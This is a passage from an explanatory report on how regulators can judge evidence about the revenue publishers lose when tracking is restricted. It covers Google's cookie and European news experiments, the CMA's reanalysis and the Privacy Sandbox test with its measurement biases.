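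Bannister made the most detailed criticism, in *Does Behavioral Targeting Make Publishers More Money?* He had a stake in the answer, as an executive at CafeMedia, an advertising company that works with publishers. He pointed out that the paper's data were three years old and predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the spread of first-price auctions and Apple's stronger tracking protection in Safari. The paper also left out much about how the publisher sold its space, such as how it set minimum prices, which other exchanges it used and what happened to unsold views. These complaints are fair, and a regulator could easily demand the missing details.

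Bannister also suspected that the researchers had recorded the wrong kind of cookie. A first-party cookie, which a website sets for itself, shows only that someone has visited that site before. If the researchers had recorded those, a small difference in price would be unsurprising. The paper contains evidence against this suspicion. It describes cookies set by the ad exchange, and when the cookie was missing, so was the record of which audiences the visitor belonged to. It also says that the overwhelming majority of bids on views with a cookie used it for behavioural targeting.

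But the Safari figures give Bannister's suspicion some support. Safari blocked third-party cookies by default in 2016, yet 84% of the Safari views in the data had a cookie. In the European data that Laub and colleagues collected that spring, only 37% of Safari views were trackable. The exchanges and countries differ, so the gap does not prove an error. Still, if some of the recorded cookies were useless to advertisers, the group with cookies would include untracked visitors, and the estimated loss would be too small. Safari also accounted for 73% of the sales without a cookie and only 38% of those with one, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the researchers separated the cookie's effect from the browser's.

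Another possible explanation for the low figure is that intermediaries keep most of what advertisers pay for tracking. Acquisti, quoted by the marketing research service WARC, says it is hard to tell what each company in the chain contributes. His data did not include intermediaries' fees, so they cannot show whether this explanation is right. Johnson and colleagues had data on more of the chain. Johnson reports that when a person opted out, advertisers' spending, intermediaries' cuts and publishers' revenue all fell by roughly the same proportion. This suggests that intermediaries did not absorb most of the loss, at least on that exchange.

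Later researchers report the paper's finding differently. Laub and colleagues cite a loss of 8%, which matches the dollar calculation, and in 2024 they still described the paper as an unpublished working paper. Johnson's slides give 11% and mention the 4% as the result of another model. Neither cites a published version with a corrected figure. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes a newer study of 200 million ad views that found a loss of about 35%.

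### What a regulator can learn from sales records

Sales records are cheap to collect because the sales have already happened. They can also cover thousands of publishers at once, which makes them useful for finding out which publishers would lose most. Beales argues that small publishers would suffer more than large ones, but Laub and colleagues estimated a loss of 13% for small publishers and 26% for large ones. A regulator with the underlying records could rerun an analysis with and without each disputed control. If the estimated loss moves from 18% to 42%, as it did for Laub and colleagues, the regulator should use the range and find out which advertisers account for the difference.

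A regulator should also ask for records of unsold views. Suppose 100 tracked views all sell for $1 each, while only 80 of 100 untracked views sell, at 80 cents each. The price falls by 20%, but revenue falls by 36%, from $100 to $64. Laub and colleagues say they measured only prices, so their estimates would not include the revenue lost on unsold views.

More records would not reveal the market-wide effect, because all of these sales took place in a market with tracking. Laub and colleagues estimate a global loss of $64 billion to $94 billion a year. They multiply their estimated losses by the share of views with tracking and apply the result to worldwide digital advertising of $585 billion. They acknowledge that this assumes the market would otherwise stay as it is. The $585 billion also includes advertising on search engines and social networks, which the study did not cover.

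Nor can sales records rule out hidden differences between people with and without cookies, as a randomised experiment can.

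## Experiments that companies run on themselves

A company that runs ad auctions can switch off tracking for a random group of users and compare what publishers earn from them and from everyone else. Google did this in 2019 and reported an average loss of 52%. The CMA then analysed the British part of the data and estimated a loss of about 70%. In a second experiment, which ended in 2025, Google hid European news from some users and found no detectable change in its own advertising revenue. Random assignment makes both comparisons much more trustworthy than one based on sales records. But Google chose what to test, and both results were useful to it when it published them.

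### The 2019 cookie experiment

*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) briefly describes an experiment by Google, where both researchers worked on advertising systems. For 96 days between May and August 2019, Google withheld cookies for a small, randomly chosen fraction of users from the automated auctions in Google Ad Manager, which sells advertising space on other companies' websites. These users saw advertisements based on information such as the page's topic, while a control group saw personalised ones as usual.

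Among the 500 publishers that earned the most from these auctions, average revenue from the affected users was 52% lower. The median publisher lost 64%. News publishers lost 62% on average, with a median of 60%. Some of the 500 lost more than 75%. Seven earned slightly more without cookies, which Google attributed to chance.

The average loss was smaller than the median, which may mean that the biggest publishers lost a smaller share of their revenue than the rest, the opposite of what Laub and colleagues found. This assumes that Google calculated the average from the publishers' combined revenue, which the biggest publishers dominate. For example, if one publisher earns $100 and loses 40%, while two others earn $10 each and lose 64%, the median loss is 64% but combined revenue falls by only 44%. Even if the biggest publishers did lose a smaller share, we can't infer much about small websites,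 because all 500 publishers were among Google's top earners.

People in the group without cookies also closed advertisements 21% more often and complained 29% more often of having seen the same one several times. Advertisers use cookies to limit how often someone sees the same advertisement, so part of the lost revenue may come from wasted repetition rather than poorer targeting.

Ravichandran and Korula say they measured only "first-order effects". They left out, for example, that advertisers might spend less or move their budgets elsewhere and that publishers would have to pay to adapt their businesses, both of which would add to the loss. The CMA later listed adjustments that would reduce the loss, such as better contextual targeting. Both lists are plausible, but Google mentioned only effects that would strengthen the case for keeping cookies.

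### How the CMA checked the result

The CMA asked Google for the British data as part of its study of online platforms. Google kept what it had not already deleted and extended the experiment to 23 September. It also sampled more users in the final two weeks, though even then the experiment included at most one in 1,000 British users. The CMA obtained records of a few million advertisements.

The records covered only winning bids in sales where Google's software acted for the publisher, the advertiser or both, so a page visit without such a sale left no record. Removing cookies changed which sales were recorded, so the two sets of recorded advertisements were not alike, even though random assignment had made the two groups of people alike. This is a selection problem. *Appendix F* describes several, which bias the estimate in different directions.

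One problem was that Google could not hide the cookie from every bidder. When another company's software sold the space, the request to bidders still carried the cookie's identifier. Google could stop its own buying software from looking up its data on the visitor, but rival bidders could still use theirs. Google's software then won only 5 to 10 of these advertisements per user, down from 30 to 40. A publisher may lose little when a rival wins instead, so including these sales would exaggerate the damage. At Google's suggestion, the CMA kept only space sold through Google's own software, where no bidder received the identifier. The CMA warned that this could introduce a new bias, because some publishers may earn a lot from the excluded sales.

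The other problems arise when advertisements disappear. Suppose 100 page visits each show two advertisements at $1, so the publisher earns $200. Without cookies, 80 of the visits show one advertisement at 50 cents, and 20 show none. The average price falls by 50%. If only visits with advertisements are recorded, revenue per recorded visit falls by 75%, from $2 to 50 cents. Total revenue falls by 80%, to $40. An analyst who compares only prices will therefore miss much of the loss.

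To deal with this, the CMA first added up the revenue from each page visit. Google's data had no label for visits, so the analysts reconstructed them from advertisements shown to the same user on the same publisher's site. They then used the control group to estimate how many visits were missing from the group without cookies. This is reasonable because two large groups chosen at random should open about the same number of pages.

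They could not correct for space that other companies' software had filled, because Google has no record of those sales. If a rival exchange sold one advertisement at 50 cents on each of the 20 empty visits in the example, the publisher would earn another $10 and the true loss would be 75%, not 80%. The CMA's estimate may therefore be somewhat too high.

After these corrections, the CMA's best estimate was a loss of about 70%. This independent estimate is higher than Google's own 52%, which is some reassurance that Google had not inflated its result. But the corrections can't be credited with the whole difference, because Google's figure is for the 500 top publishers worldwide, while the CMA's is for page visits by British users with cookies.

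The measured loss depends heavily on which users are counted. The CMA left out people whose browsers carried no cookie and people who had opted out of personalised advertising, because the experiment did not affect them. Google had already excluded signed-in users whose account data it was using to choose advertisements, reasoning that removing a cookie changes little when the account supplies equivalent information. These users made up 20% to 30% of the traffic through its selling software. Excluding them is sensible for measuring the value of tracking, but a publisher facing a ban on third-party cookies would want to count them too. If they brought in a quarter of revenue and that quarter did not change, a 70% loss on the rest would be a 52.5% loss overall.

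The CMA also looked at which users accounted for the loss, using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares people with and without the change across many combinations of traits. Thornton and colleagues report a larger loss for users with older cookies, whose profiles are probably more complete, and a smaller one for users of Safari and Firefox, which already restricted tracking. The result for older cookies, like Beales and Eisenach's figures, does not show whether a cookie's age itself adds value.

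British newspapers gave the CMA their own comparisons. The *Telegraph*'s publisher reported prices 50% to 60% lower on Safari than on Chrome. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, earned 70% to 80% less per page on Safari and Firefox than on browsers that still allowed third-party cookies. These figures are close to the CMA's estimate, but nobody assigned readers to browsers at random, and the publishers were worried about Google's plan to remove cookies from Chrome.

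Thornton and colleagues call the 70% a short-run effect of blocking cookies for a small subset of advertisements. Because of displacement, the 70% is better evidence of what happens to a publisher that loses cookies while its competitors keep them than of what would happen under a general ban. For the same reason, the newspapers' figures are not a good guide to a general ban either.

### Lessons for regulators

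The analysts could make these corrections only because the CMA had asked for individual transactions. If Google had sent the average price in each group, they could not have grouped advertisements by visit or removed the auctions in which rivals could still see the cookie. They did not know in advance that they would need to do either, so Thornton and colleagues advise regulators to keep the analysis flexible. They also recommend sharing the code with the company.

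This approach makes more work for the regulator, but Thornton and colleagues consider it manageable with free software, rented computing and a few specialists on staff. For another part of the same study, the CMA processed a week of Google and Bing searches from the whole of the UK, between 3 and 4 billion in total. Privacy was not a serious obstacle, because the analysts could anonymise transactions and encrypt sensitive search terms.

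But the records, though detailed, lacked data that the CMA needed to measure the loss properly, namely losing bids, page visits without advertisements and sales through other exchanges. Before an experiment starts, a regulator with the legal power to do so should therefore tell the company which data to keep. The CMA proposed experimental designs in advance for the later industry-wide test of Google's replacements for cookies (Jenkins and Mitchell, 2023, *Privacy Sandbox*).

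### The European news experiment

A 2019 EU copyright law gave press publishers new rights over extended previews of their articles, and Google now has licensing agreements covering more than 4,400 publications. How much Google should pay publishers depends partly on how much advertising revenue news brings in. In *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*, Liu (2025), a director of economics at Google, describes an experiment the company ran to measure this revenue.

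From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google hid 13,409 European press sites from 1% of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Another 1% served as a control group. The test covered Google Search, Google News and Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Google kept people in the same group throughout, as far as it could recognise them, to give their habits time to change.

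The design has several strengths. Google first ran a placebo test, in which neither group saw any change, to check that the groups behaved alike. During the experiment, the hidden sites appeared at least 96% less often. Google also counted revenue from all of these users' searches, not only searches for news, so it would have noticed if people who came for news made fewer other searches, such as for hotels. It planned to end the experiment once the trends in Search users, Search revenue and Discover revenue had levelled off.

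The table gives the results for the last four weeks.

| Source of advertising revenue | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Discover | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| Maps, travel, shopping and similar | +0.13% | −0.45% to +0.72% |
| Display advertising, including YouTube | −0.08% | −1.01% to +0.85% |
| All of these, weighted by profit margin | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

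The number of daily Search users fell by 0.8%, but Search revenue did not. Liu infers that people gave up searches that earned Google little or nothing. In the blog post *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025), he wrote that European news in Search "has no measurable impact" on Google's advertising revenue.

The finding of no measurable impact does not rule out a small one. For every €1 billion of Search revenue, the interval runs from a loss of €4.8 million to a gain of €5.2 million. A loss too small for Google to detect could still be a lot of money for newspapers, and outsiders cannot work out how much, because Google published percentages and blacked out confidential parts of its charts. Liu also says that the experiment would have detected an effect as small as 0.5%, but with this margin of error, it would have detected a true loss of that size only about half the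 time. The loss would have to be about 0.7% for an 80% chance of detection.

The display advertising result is weaker still. Google could not link the experiment to display advertising for signed-out users, so their data would show no effect even if there were one, which pulls the average towards zero. For signed-in users, the estimate is a loss of 0.43%, with an interval from a loss of 2.14% to a gain of 1.29%.

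Discover did lose revenue, and much more in some countries, with falls of about 9% in Belgium and 10% in Denmark. It had also lost 5.5% of its users by the end of the experiment, and Google projected that this loss would grow to 7.3% before settling. Discover earns only a small part of Google's revenue, however, so these losses do little to change the overall result.

*Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) reports the reactions of publishers and their advisers. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer whose firm is helping to lead a claim against Google for UK publishers, argued that users stayed with Google because it never told them that anything was missing. Researchers often don't tell participants what is being tested, so that their expectations don't affect the result. But if Google openly dropped European news for everyone, newspapers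 would report it, rival search engines could advertise the difference, and some users might leave for good. The losses from those reactions are part of what news is worth to Google, and an eleven-week test on unaware users could not measure them.

Chris Duncan, a former newspaper executive, called the study carefully constructed but pointed out that Google had removed only some of the news. Publishers based outside the European Economic Area stayed, and Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, was among the sites that gained the most clicks. Removing only the publications covered by European copyright law was reasonable for negotiations under that law, but the result does not show that news as a whole is worthless to Google.

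David Buttle, a media consultant who used to work for the *Financial Times*, objected that Google had published the number of daily users and not the number of searches. Someone who cuts back from ten searches a day to five still counts as a daily user. Google replied that revenue was what mattered, and it is right about this because it measured revenue directly. Buttle also complained that Google profits from the data it collects about users, which is harder to dismiss. Google says it looked at all revenue, but it could keep earning money from data collected during those eleven weeks long after they ended.

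News Media Europe, which represents publishers, complained that Google had set the criteria "by and for itself". Google later added a note to Liu's post saying that an outside firm, Coalfire, had confirmed that the setup, execution and calculations were accurate. This check makes a simple mistake less likely, but it doesn't address the objections to what Google chose to test. It also doesn't give other researchers the data to try a different analysis, like the one the CMA did of the cookie experiment.

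### What Google stood to gain

Google had an interest in the result of the news experiment because the less revenue European news brings in, the stronger its argument for paying publishers little. Liu says the experiment grew out of the copyright negotiations. The argument also matters in the UK, where the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to do more to secure fair terms for publishers' content. It has since said that it could bring forward further measures if necessary.

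Google had conflicting interests in the cookie experiment. According to Thornton and colleagues, it took about 30% of what advertisers spent when its software handled both ends of a sale, so a large fall in publishers' revenue would also have cut its own fees. That gave it a reason to publish a high estimate while other browsers were blocking cookies. But removing cookies could also have helped Google against its rivals, a concern that Jenkins and Mitchell mention and the British data give some support to. When Google's software sold the space, blocking cookies reduced purchases through rival buying software from 20–30 advertisements per user to 5–10. Purchases through Google's own buying software fell only from 40–50 to 30–40.

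A high estimate was also awkward for Google because it gave a competition authority reason to think that Google's large store of data was valuable. Early in 2020, months after publishing the result, Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome. It is unclear which estimate would have served Google best, so there is less reason to suspect bias in the cookie estimate than in the news estimate.

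Neither experiment shows signs that Google manipulated the data. But both were small tests of changes that would work differently at full scale, which probably moved both results in Google's favour. The cookie experiment probably overstates the loss from a general ban, and the news experiment probably understates what Google would lose by dropping European news openly.

Google also decides which of its experiments the public hears about. It ran 16,871 experiments on live search traffic in 2023, according to Liu. *Appendix F* mentions one on search advertising, in which switching off any one of three kinds of audience data, including demographics, reduced revenue by no more than 5%. Someone who knew only the 52% figure might have expected a much larger effect. Before relying on a company's published experiment, a regulator should ask for a list of every test the company has run on the same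 question, including unpublished ones.

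## The industry-wide test supervised by the UK competition authority

In early 2024, Google blocked third-party cookies for a randomly chosen 1% of Chrome traffic and let advertising companies and publishers measure the effect on their own businesses. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority helped design the test and collected the results. Publishers typically earned about 30% less per view without cookies, even with Google's replacement tools switched on. This is the closest anyone has come to a verified estimate of the cost of a privacy limit, because more than 20 businesses besides Google measured the effect in the same groups of browsers.

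### Google's plan and its commitments

Google's replacement tools, called the Privacy Sandbox, were meant to do most of what third-party cookies do while revealing less about each person. Johnson describes the main ones in *The Economics of PEAT*. With Protected Audience, a shop could have a visitor's browser store her interest in its products. When she later opened another site, the browser ran an auction and picked a matching advertisement, so the record of her interest never left her device. With Topics, the browser chose five subjects each week from the sites she visited, added a sixth at random, and gave advertisers up to three. A third tool, Attribution Reporting, gave advertisers data on the sales that followed their advertisements, with random noise added to hide individuals.

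The CMA began investigating the plan in January 2021. It worried that Google would take tracking data away from rivals while keeping its own (CMA, 2025). Rivals also knew much less than Google about how well the tools worked, and didn't trust what Google told them.

In February 2022, the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the tools, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit its use of personal data once the cookies were gone. It also had to test how the tools affected publishers and advertisers. The deal ended the investigation without a ruling on whether Google had broken the law, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. ING Bank, as monitoring trustee, oversaw Google's use of data and its treatment of rivals.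 Checking the test results was not one of the bank's duties, so the CMA had to do that.

### The test groups

Google randomly assigned browsers to groups and gave each browser a label that advertising companies could read. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes four groups.

| Group | Third-party cookies | Replacement tools | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
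| Status quo | Used | Not used | 1% |
| Neither | Blocked | Not used | 0.25% |
| Tools only | Blocked | Used | 0.75% |
| Label only | Left on, but testers were to ignore them | Used | 7.5% |

Comparing the status quo group with the group that had neither cookies nor the tools shows the cost of losing cookies, and comparing that second group with the tools-only group shows the benefit of the tools. In the 2019 experiment, some rival bidders could still read the cookie's identifier. In this test, Chrome itself blocked the cookie, so in principle no bidder received it.

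Many companies handle too few sales to learn much from 0.75% of traffic, so Google also offered a label-only group ten times as large. But Chrome still sent cookies from the browsers in this group, and companies outside the test could use them.

In November 2022, more than a year before Google blocked any cookies, the CMA first published its ideas for the test in *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies*. In later guidance, it asked companies to report confidence intervals and not to let advertisers choose their own group. Google gave the CMA an analysis showing that the groups were similar in traits such as time spent browsing and the share of users in the UK. Companies could still decide which groups to compare and what to measure, which made the results harder to combine.

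### What the testers reported

Google and 23 other businesses submitted results. The table shows what publishers earned with the tools instead of cookies, compared with the status quo. Ad Manager and AdSense are Google's two main services for selling publishers' ad space.

| Change from the status quo | Other testers | Ad Manager | AdSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per view | −30% (median of ten; range about −20% to −50%) | −27% | −15% |
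| Number of views sold | −3%, −14%, −34%, −52% | +8% | −4% |
| Total publisher revenue | −43%, −58%, −74% | −21% | −18% |

Google's figures are consistent with each other. Ad Manager earned 73% as much per view but sold 8% more views, which implies that total revenue fell by about 21% (0.73 × 1.08 ≈ 0.79).

The larger falls in total revenue may overstate what websites lost. Two of the three results came from advertising companies, which may have data only on the sales they handle themselves. A 74% fall in the revenue one of them brings in could therefore be a much smaller loss to the websites it works with. Revenue per view is better for comparing testers, though it leaves out views that nobody bought.

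Advertisers' spending fell by 11% and 14% on Google's two buying services and by 42%, 60% and 67% at three other testers. Differences between their businesses probably explain much of this gap. Some of the other testers specialise in retargeting, showing advertisements to people who have already visited a shop's website, which depends heavily on recognising the same person elsewhere. On Display & Video 360, the Google service with the 14% fall, spending on retargeting campaigns fell by 47% to 51%. A retargeting company could therefore accurately report a loss several times Google's average.

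The measured effect depends even more on the choice of outcome. In a companion study of more than 2,000 advertisers that used retargeting, Johnson and his colleagues found that clicks fell by 88% without cookies or tools. The advertisers' total sales and other conversions fell by only about 4%, because most of their customers arrived by other routes. The fall in clicks would matter more to an advertising company paid by the click than to a shop, which would care about its total sales.

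On its own sites, Google tested only the effect of measuring sales with Attribution Reporting instead of cookies. The CMA published the results as ranges, a loss of 0–10% for Search and 10–20% for YouTube. In the 2019 experiment, blocking cookies had almost no effect on YouTube. The results may differ because Google trained separate bidding software for each group in this test. If advertisers can't see which advertisements lead to sales, their software learns to bid less, and an experiment could miss this if all groups share the same software.

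### Which way the errors point

The CMA went through the weaknesses of the test at length, and they do not all push in the same direction.

Few companies had adapted their software to the new tools by early 2024, so auctions in the tools-only group had fewer bidders than if Google had removed cookies for everyone, which makes the loss look too large. This bias is probably worst in Google's own results, because Google tested between January and March, before most other companies had started. The bias's effect on price is less certain than its effect on total revenue, because publishers also offered fewer views through the tools. The comparison between the group with cookies and the group with neither cookies nor the tools should be much less biased, since bidding without either required no new software.

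Missing labels make the revenue loss look too small. A company buying ad space learned which group a browser was in only if the exchange passed on the label. Some exchanges did not, and more labels went missing in the status quo group than in the tools-only group. Suppose the true revenue is $100 with cookies and $40 with the tools. If a third of the status quo sales lose their labels, the tester counts only $67 there and reports a loss of 40% instead of 60%. Criteo, an advertising company that does a lot of retargeting, estimated that ignoring missing labels could inflate publishers' measured revenue in the tools-only group by around 50%, as in this example.

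Cookie data also affected auctions that were meant to run without it. Some sellers recognised a reader by other means and sent bidders an identifier as though it had come from a cookie, a practice called ID bridging. Many bidders also used software trained on past cookie data. Both practices raise revenue in the groups without cookies, so the measured loss is too small. In the label-only group, a tester that ignored the cookie had to bid against companies that could still read it. It therefore probably did worse than it would have if nobody had cookies, which would make the measured loss too large. The CMA gave most weight to results from browsers in which Chrome had blocked cookies.

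As in 2019, the test probably overstates the loss from a general ban. Chrome had blocked cookies on only 1% of traffic, so advertisers could shift spending to the rest. Google said that its software treats each ad view largely independently, which should limit this displacement except in campaigns with fixed budgets.

Some testers tried to deal with displacement by forcing advertisers to spend the same amount in each group. This can hide the loss to publishers. Suppose an advertiser would spend $100 on browsers with cookies and $60 on browsers without. If the tester makes it spend $80 on each, publishers' records will show no loss. A publisher usually can't tell which of its buyers equalised spending, so it can't correct for it. The CMA seems undecided about how much this matters. In one passage of its report, it gives the results from publishers and exchanges less weight because of equalised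 spending. In a later passage, it gives them "consistently high weight" and describes the practice as infrequent in the reports it reviewed.

The tools still had bugs and did not yet work with all the advertising space that cookies could serve, so the results could have improved with time. But running auctions inside the browser was slow, and the CMA thought the delays could get worse if more companies took part.

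Google's headline figures excluded traffic that the tools could not yet handle but that Google planned to support later, which made the tools look better than they were. The exclusion raised measured spending on Display & Video 360 by 16%, and Criteo's data showed a similar effect. Many other testers made the same choice. Excluding this traffic is reasonable for predicting how the finished tools would perform, but it understates what publishers would have lost if Google had removed cookies in 2024. The CMA obtained Google's results with this traffic included, and several were worse.

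The CMA did not try to combine these biases into a corrected estimate, and treated the results as indicative of the effects at the time. The test measured fairly well what losing cookies cost publishers, though only for a small share of browsers. It was a less reliable guide to the value of the tools, which depended on how many companies were using them.

### Who took part and what they wanted

Google paid some companies to take part, through testing grants it announced in July 2023. Recipients had to submit their results to the CMA, so they could not withhold results they disliked. The size of the grant did not depend on what a company found or how it ran its test, so the CMA saw little risk that the money would change anyone's behaviour.

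The other participants volunteered. Google pointed out that the businesses hit hardest had the most reason to report, and the CMA thought worried advertisers were more likely to join. If so, the other testers' results would exaggerate the average loss. Bidders could also see which group a browser was in, so a company that wanted the tools to fail could have bid less for views in the group testing them. The CMA saw no clear sign that anyone did this, but most reports lacked the data to rule it out.

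Criteo's results show how a company can use a real finding to support its commercial position. Parsons, Criteo's chief product officer, wrote in *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* that publishers would lose an average of 60% of their Chrome revenue if Google removed cookies. The article also includes a long list of changes that Criteo wanted Google to make. The test was large, covering most of Criteo's 18,000 advertisers, and it dealt carefully with lost labels. But it could measure only the business that went through Criteo, not what publishers earned from other buyers instead.

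Parsons also reported that Ad Manager's share of spending rose from 23% with cookies to 83% with the tools. He calls this a 360% increase, but it is 260%, since the new share is 3.6 times the old one. If the shift had lasted, it would have confirmed the CMA's original worry about competition. The CMA was cautious about this result because hardly any of Ad Manager's rivals were ready to use Protected Audience at scale, and wider adoption would probably have reduced Google's share.

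Google had the opposite interest, since it needed to persuade the CMA that the tools worked, and it reported smaller losses than most other testers. This difference alone doesn't show that either side distorted its results, because they ran different kinds of campaigns, at different times, on different websites. Still, a regulator that had received only Google's report, or only Criteo's, would have been misled.

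### An independent study of publishers' revenue

Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, used the same test to study more than 200 million views on the sites of over 5,000 publishers. *PNAS* published the study in May 2026. Publishers' revenue fell by 29.1% without cookies or the privacy tools meant to replace them, and the tools recovered only 4.2% of the lost revenue.

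The data came from Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites. Raptive sells ads through many exchanges, so the researchers could see what a publisher earned from a view whichever exchange sold it. This avoids the main weakness of results from a single exchange. But Raptive's sites mostly cover subjects such as food, home and family, so the estimate may not hold for newspapers.

The researchers are academics, but their work has links to the industry. Boston University discloses that the Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped pay for it. Raptive makes its money from advertising and had publicly argued that the tools were not ready. Bannister, who criticised the 4% estimate, is one of its executives. Johnson has said that he tends to accept cookies himself because doing so benefits publishers. These interests are a reason to check the data, but random assignment left the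 researchers much less room for choices that could change the result than ordinary sales records would have.

The 29.1% is an average over all views, including those that had no cookie even in the status quo group. For views that normally carry a cookie, the loss was about 35%, the figure in the university's article. In an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the advertising value of cookies*, Kobayashi said that these views lost about 66% of their revenue in the EU and 33% in the United States. He attributes the difference to the GDPR, which makes it harder to use other identifiers, such as scrambled email addresses, without consent. American publishers that lose cookies can often still recognise their readers through such identifiers, but European publishers are less likely to be able to.

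If this explanation is right, the 29.1% is the cost of losing cookies while most other tracking continues, and a rule against all tracking would cost a single publisher more. The explanation might also help explain why the CMA's 2019 estimate, which covered British users with cookies, was as high as 70%. But Europe and America differ in other ways, and the GDPR was not assigned at random.

Some economists expect publishers to adapt to the loss of cookies, but Johnson replies that by 2024 they had already had years to do so, because Safari and Firefox blocked cookies. They adapted mostly by using new ways to identify people, not by improving contextual targeting. His argument weakens the view that revenue will recover quickly under a strict rule. Because of displacement, it doesn't establish the effect on the whole market, though Johnson expects advertisers who can't measure their sales to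 spend less overall.

Google (2024) describes its results as progress since 2019. Without cookies or tools, publishers on Ad Manager lost 34% of their automated advertising revenue, compared with 52% in the earlier experiment. The comparison is loose because the new figure is not limited to the top 500 publishers. Publishers may well have become less dependent on cookies, but the size of the change can't be determined from these two figures.

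### How much revenue the tools recovered

The recovery rate is the share of the loss that the tools make good. If revenue falls by L₀ without cookies or tools and by L₁ with the tools, then

recovery rate = (L₀ − L₁) / L₀.

Companies do not always use "recovery" in this sense. Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reported an "89% recovery" in advertisers' spending on one of its services, meaning that spending with the tools was 89% of its level with cookies, or 11% lower. Without the tools, spending would have been about 21% lower, which would have counted as a recovery of about 79% by Google's measure. By the formula above, the tools recovered 10 of those 21 points, or a little under half.

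The CMA reports that revenue per view for publishers on Ad Manager fell by 27% with the tools, and that the tools reduced the fall by 13 percentage points. This implies a fall of 40% without the tools and a recovery rate of 13/40, or about a third.

However, this calculation is probably wrong. The CMA's 13 points for Ad Manager and 3 points for AdSense are the same gains Google published for total revenue, not revenue per view. Elsewhere in its report, the CMA puts Google's recovery rate per view at around 11%. If that is correct, revenue per view on Ad Manager fell by about 30% without the tools, and the tools restored only 3 points of that loss. The 13 points seem to belong to total revenue, for which the recovery rate is 13/34, or 38%.

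The gap between 11% and 38% would mean that the tools helped Ad Manager mainly by letting it sell more views, and only a little by raising prices. Ad Manager may have taken some of those extra sales from rival exchanges. If a publisher sells 50 views through Ad Manager and 50 through a rival, and the tools shift four of the rival's views to Ad Manager, Ad Manager's sales rise by 8%, but the publisher still sells 100 views. This shift would raise a recovery rate based on Ad Manager's total revenue but would not appear as a gain in Raptive's records. The CMA saw signs of such a shift towards Google in the test, but gave them little weight because so few rivals were taking part.

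At first, Gu and colleagues also found a recovery rate of 11%. With revenue per view in the status quo group set at 100, a view earned 71.76 without cookies or tools and 74.86 with the tools, so the tools recovered 3.10 of the 28.24 lost. Johnson explains why the rate later fell. Advertisements took roughly two seconds to appear in the tools-only group, instead of one, and some readers left before they loaded. These views earned nothing, but they were missing from the records because no advertisement appeared.

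The researchers used the sizes of the groups to work out how many views were missing. Google had assigned the tools-only group three times as much traffic as the group with neither, so it should have had three times as many views. It had 3.1% fewer than that. Counting the missing views as zero lowers average revenue with the tools to 74.86 × 0.969, or 72.54. The recovery is then only 0.78 out of 28.24, or 2.8%. In the later version of the study, 2.9% of views are missing and the recovery rate is 4.2%.

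The difference from Google's 11% per view comes mostly from counting the advertisements that never loaded. The measured benefit was so small that a small correction to revenue removed most of it. For the same reason, a slightly faster auction could have raised the recovery rate several times over. Index Exchange, which sells advertising space for publishers, found prices 36% lower with neither cookies nor tools and 33% lower with the tools, according to MediaPost's *33% decline in CPMs seen in Sandbox-enabled impressions*. That is a recovery rate of about 8%.

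These figures don't show how well the tools could have worked if everyone had used them. In AdExchanger's *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies*, Johnson points out that if nobody used the tools, the measured benefit would be zero however good they were. The tools seem to have worked better where companies had more reason to use them. In the EU, they recovered about 23% of publishers' losses, compared with 2.4% in the United States. The companion study of advertisers found that a dollar spent through the tools brought in nearly as many clicks and sales as a dollar spent using cookies, but advertisers couldn't find enough ad space to buy.

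### How the plan ended

Google published its main results on 22 July 2024. On the same day, it announced that it would no longer remove third-party cookies from Chrome and would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025, it also dropped the plan to ask users. The CMA published its summary of the test in June 2025, after Google had abandoned the change being tested.

The researchers partly disagree about why Google gave up its plan. Boston University quotes their paper as saying that its findings and those of other studies "informed Google's decision". But Kobayashi told Seufert that the main reason was probably the competition cases against Google in the United States and Europe. He also blames Google's repeated delays for the weak results, because companies were reluctant to rebuild their systems for a deadline that kept moving. If he is right, uncertainty about the plan made the tools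 look worse in the test, and the poor results made the plan harder to defend.

The CMA proposed to release Google from its commitments, and all fifteen organisations that responded to the consultation objected. Some feared that Google would change its mind again or restrict tracking in other ways. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies and that it had no evidence of any new plan to remove them. It released the commitments on 17 October 2025, and Google announced the same day that it was retiring Protected Audience, Topics and Attribution Reporting. Chrome never blocked cookies for everyone, so nobody could compare the test's 30% with what publishers would have lost if it had.

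## What happened to revenue after privacy rules took effect

Some privacy rules have changed large parts of a market at once, as when Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser in 2020. Researchers have compared prices, revenue or output before and after these changes. Unlike a test on 1% of browsers, a rule in force gives companies a reason to adapt, and some studies find that the losses largely faded within a year, while others find lasting harm. The findings differ partly because companies sometimes found other ways to track people.

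### Comparing changes instead of levels

Revenue can change for other reasons after a rule takes effect, so researchers usually add a comparison group that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a rule stops tracking on iPhones but not on Android phones, and a website's ad price per thousand views changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| Android | $1.00 | $1.10 |

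The iPhone price fell by 10 cents while the Android price rose by 10 cents. If the iPhone price would also have risen by 10 cents without the rule, it would have reached $1.30, so the rule cost the website 20 cents, or about 15%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (iPhone after − iPhone before) − (Android after − Android before).

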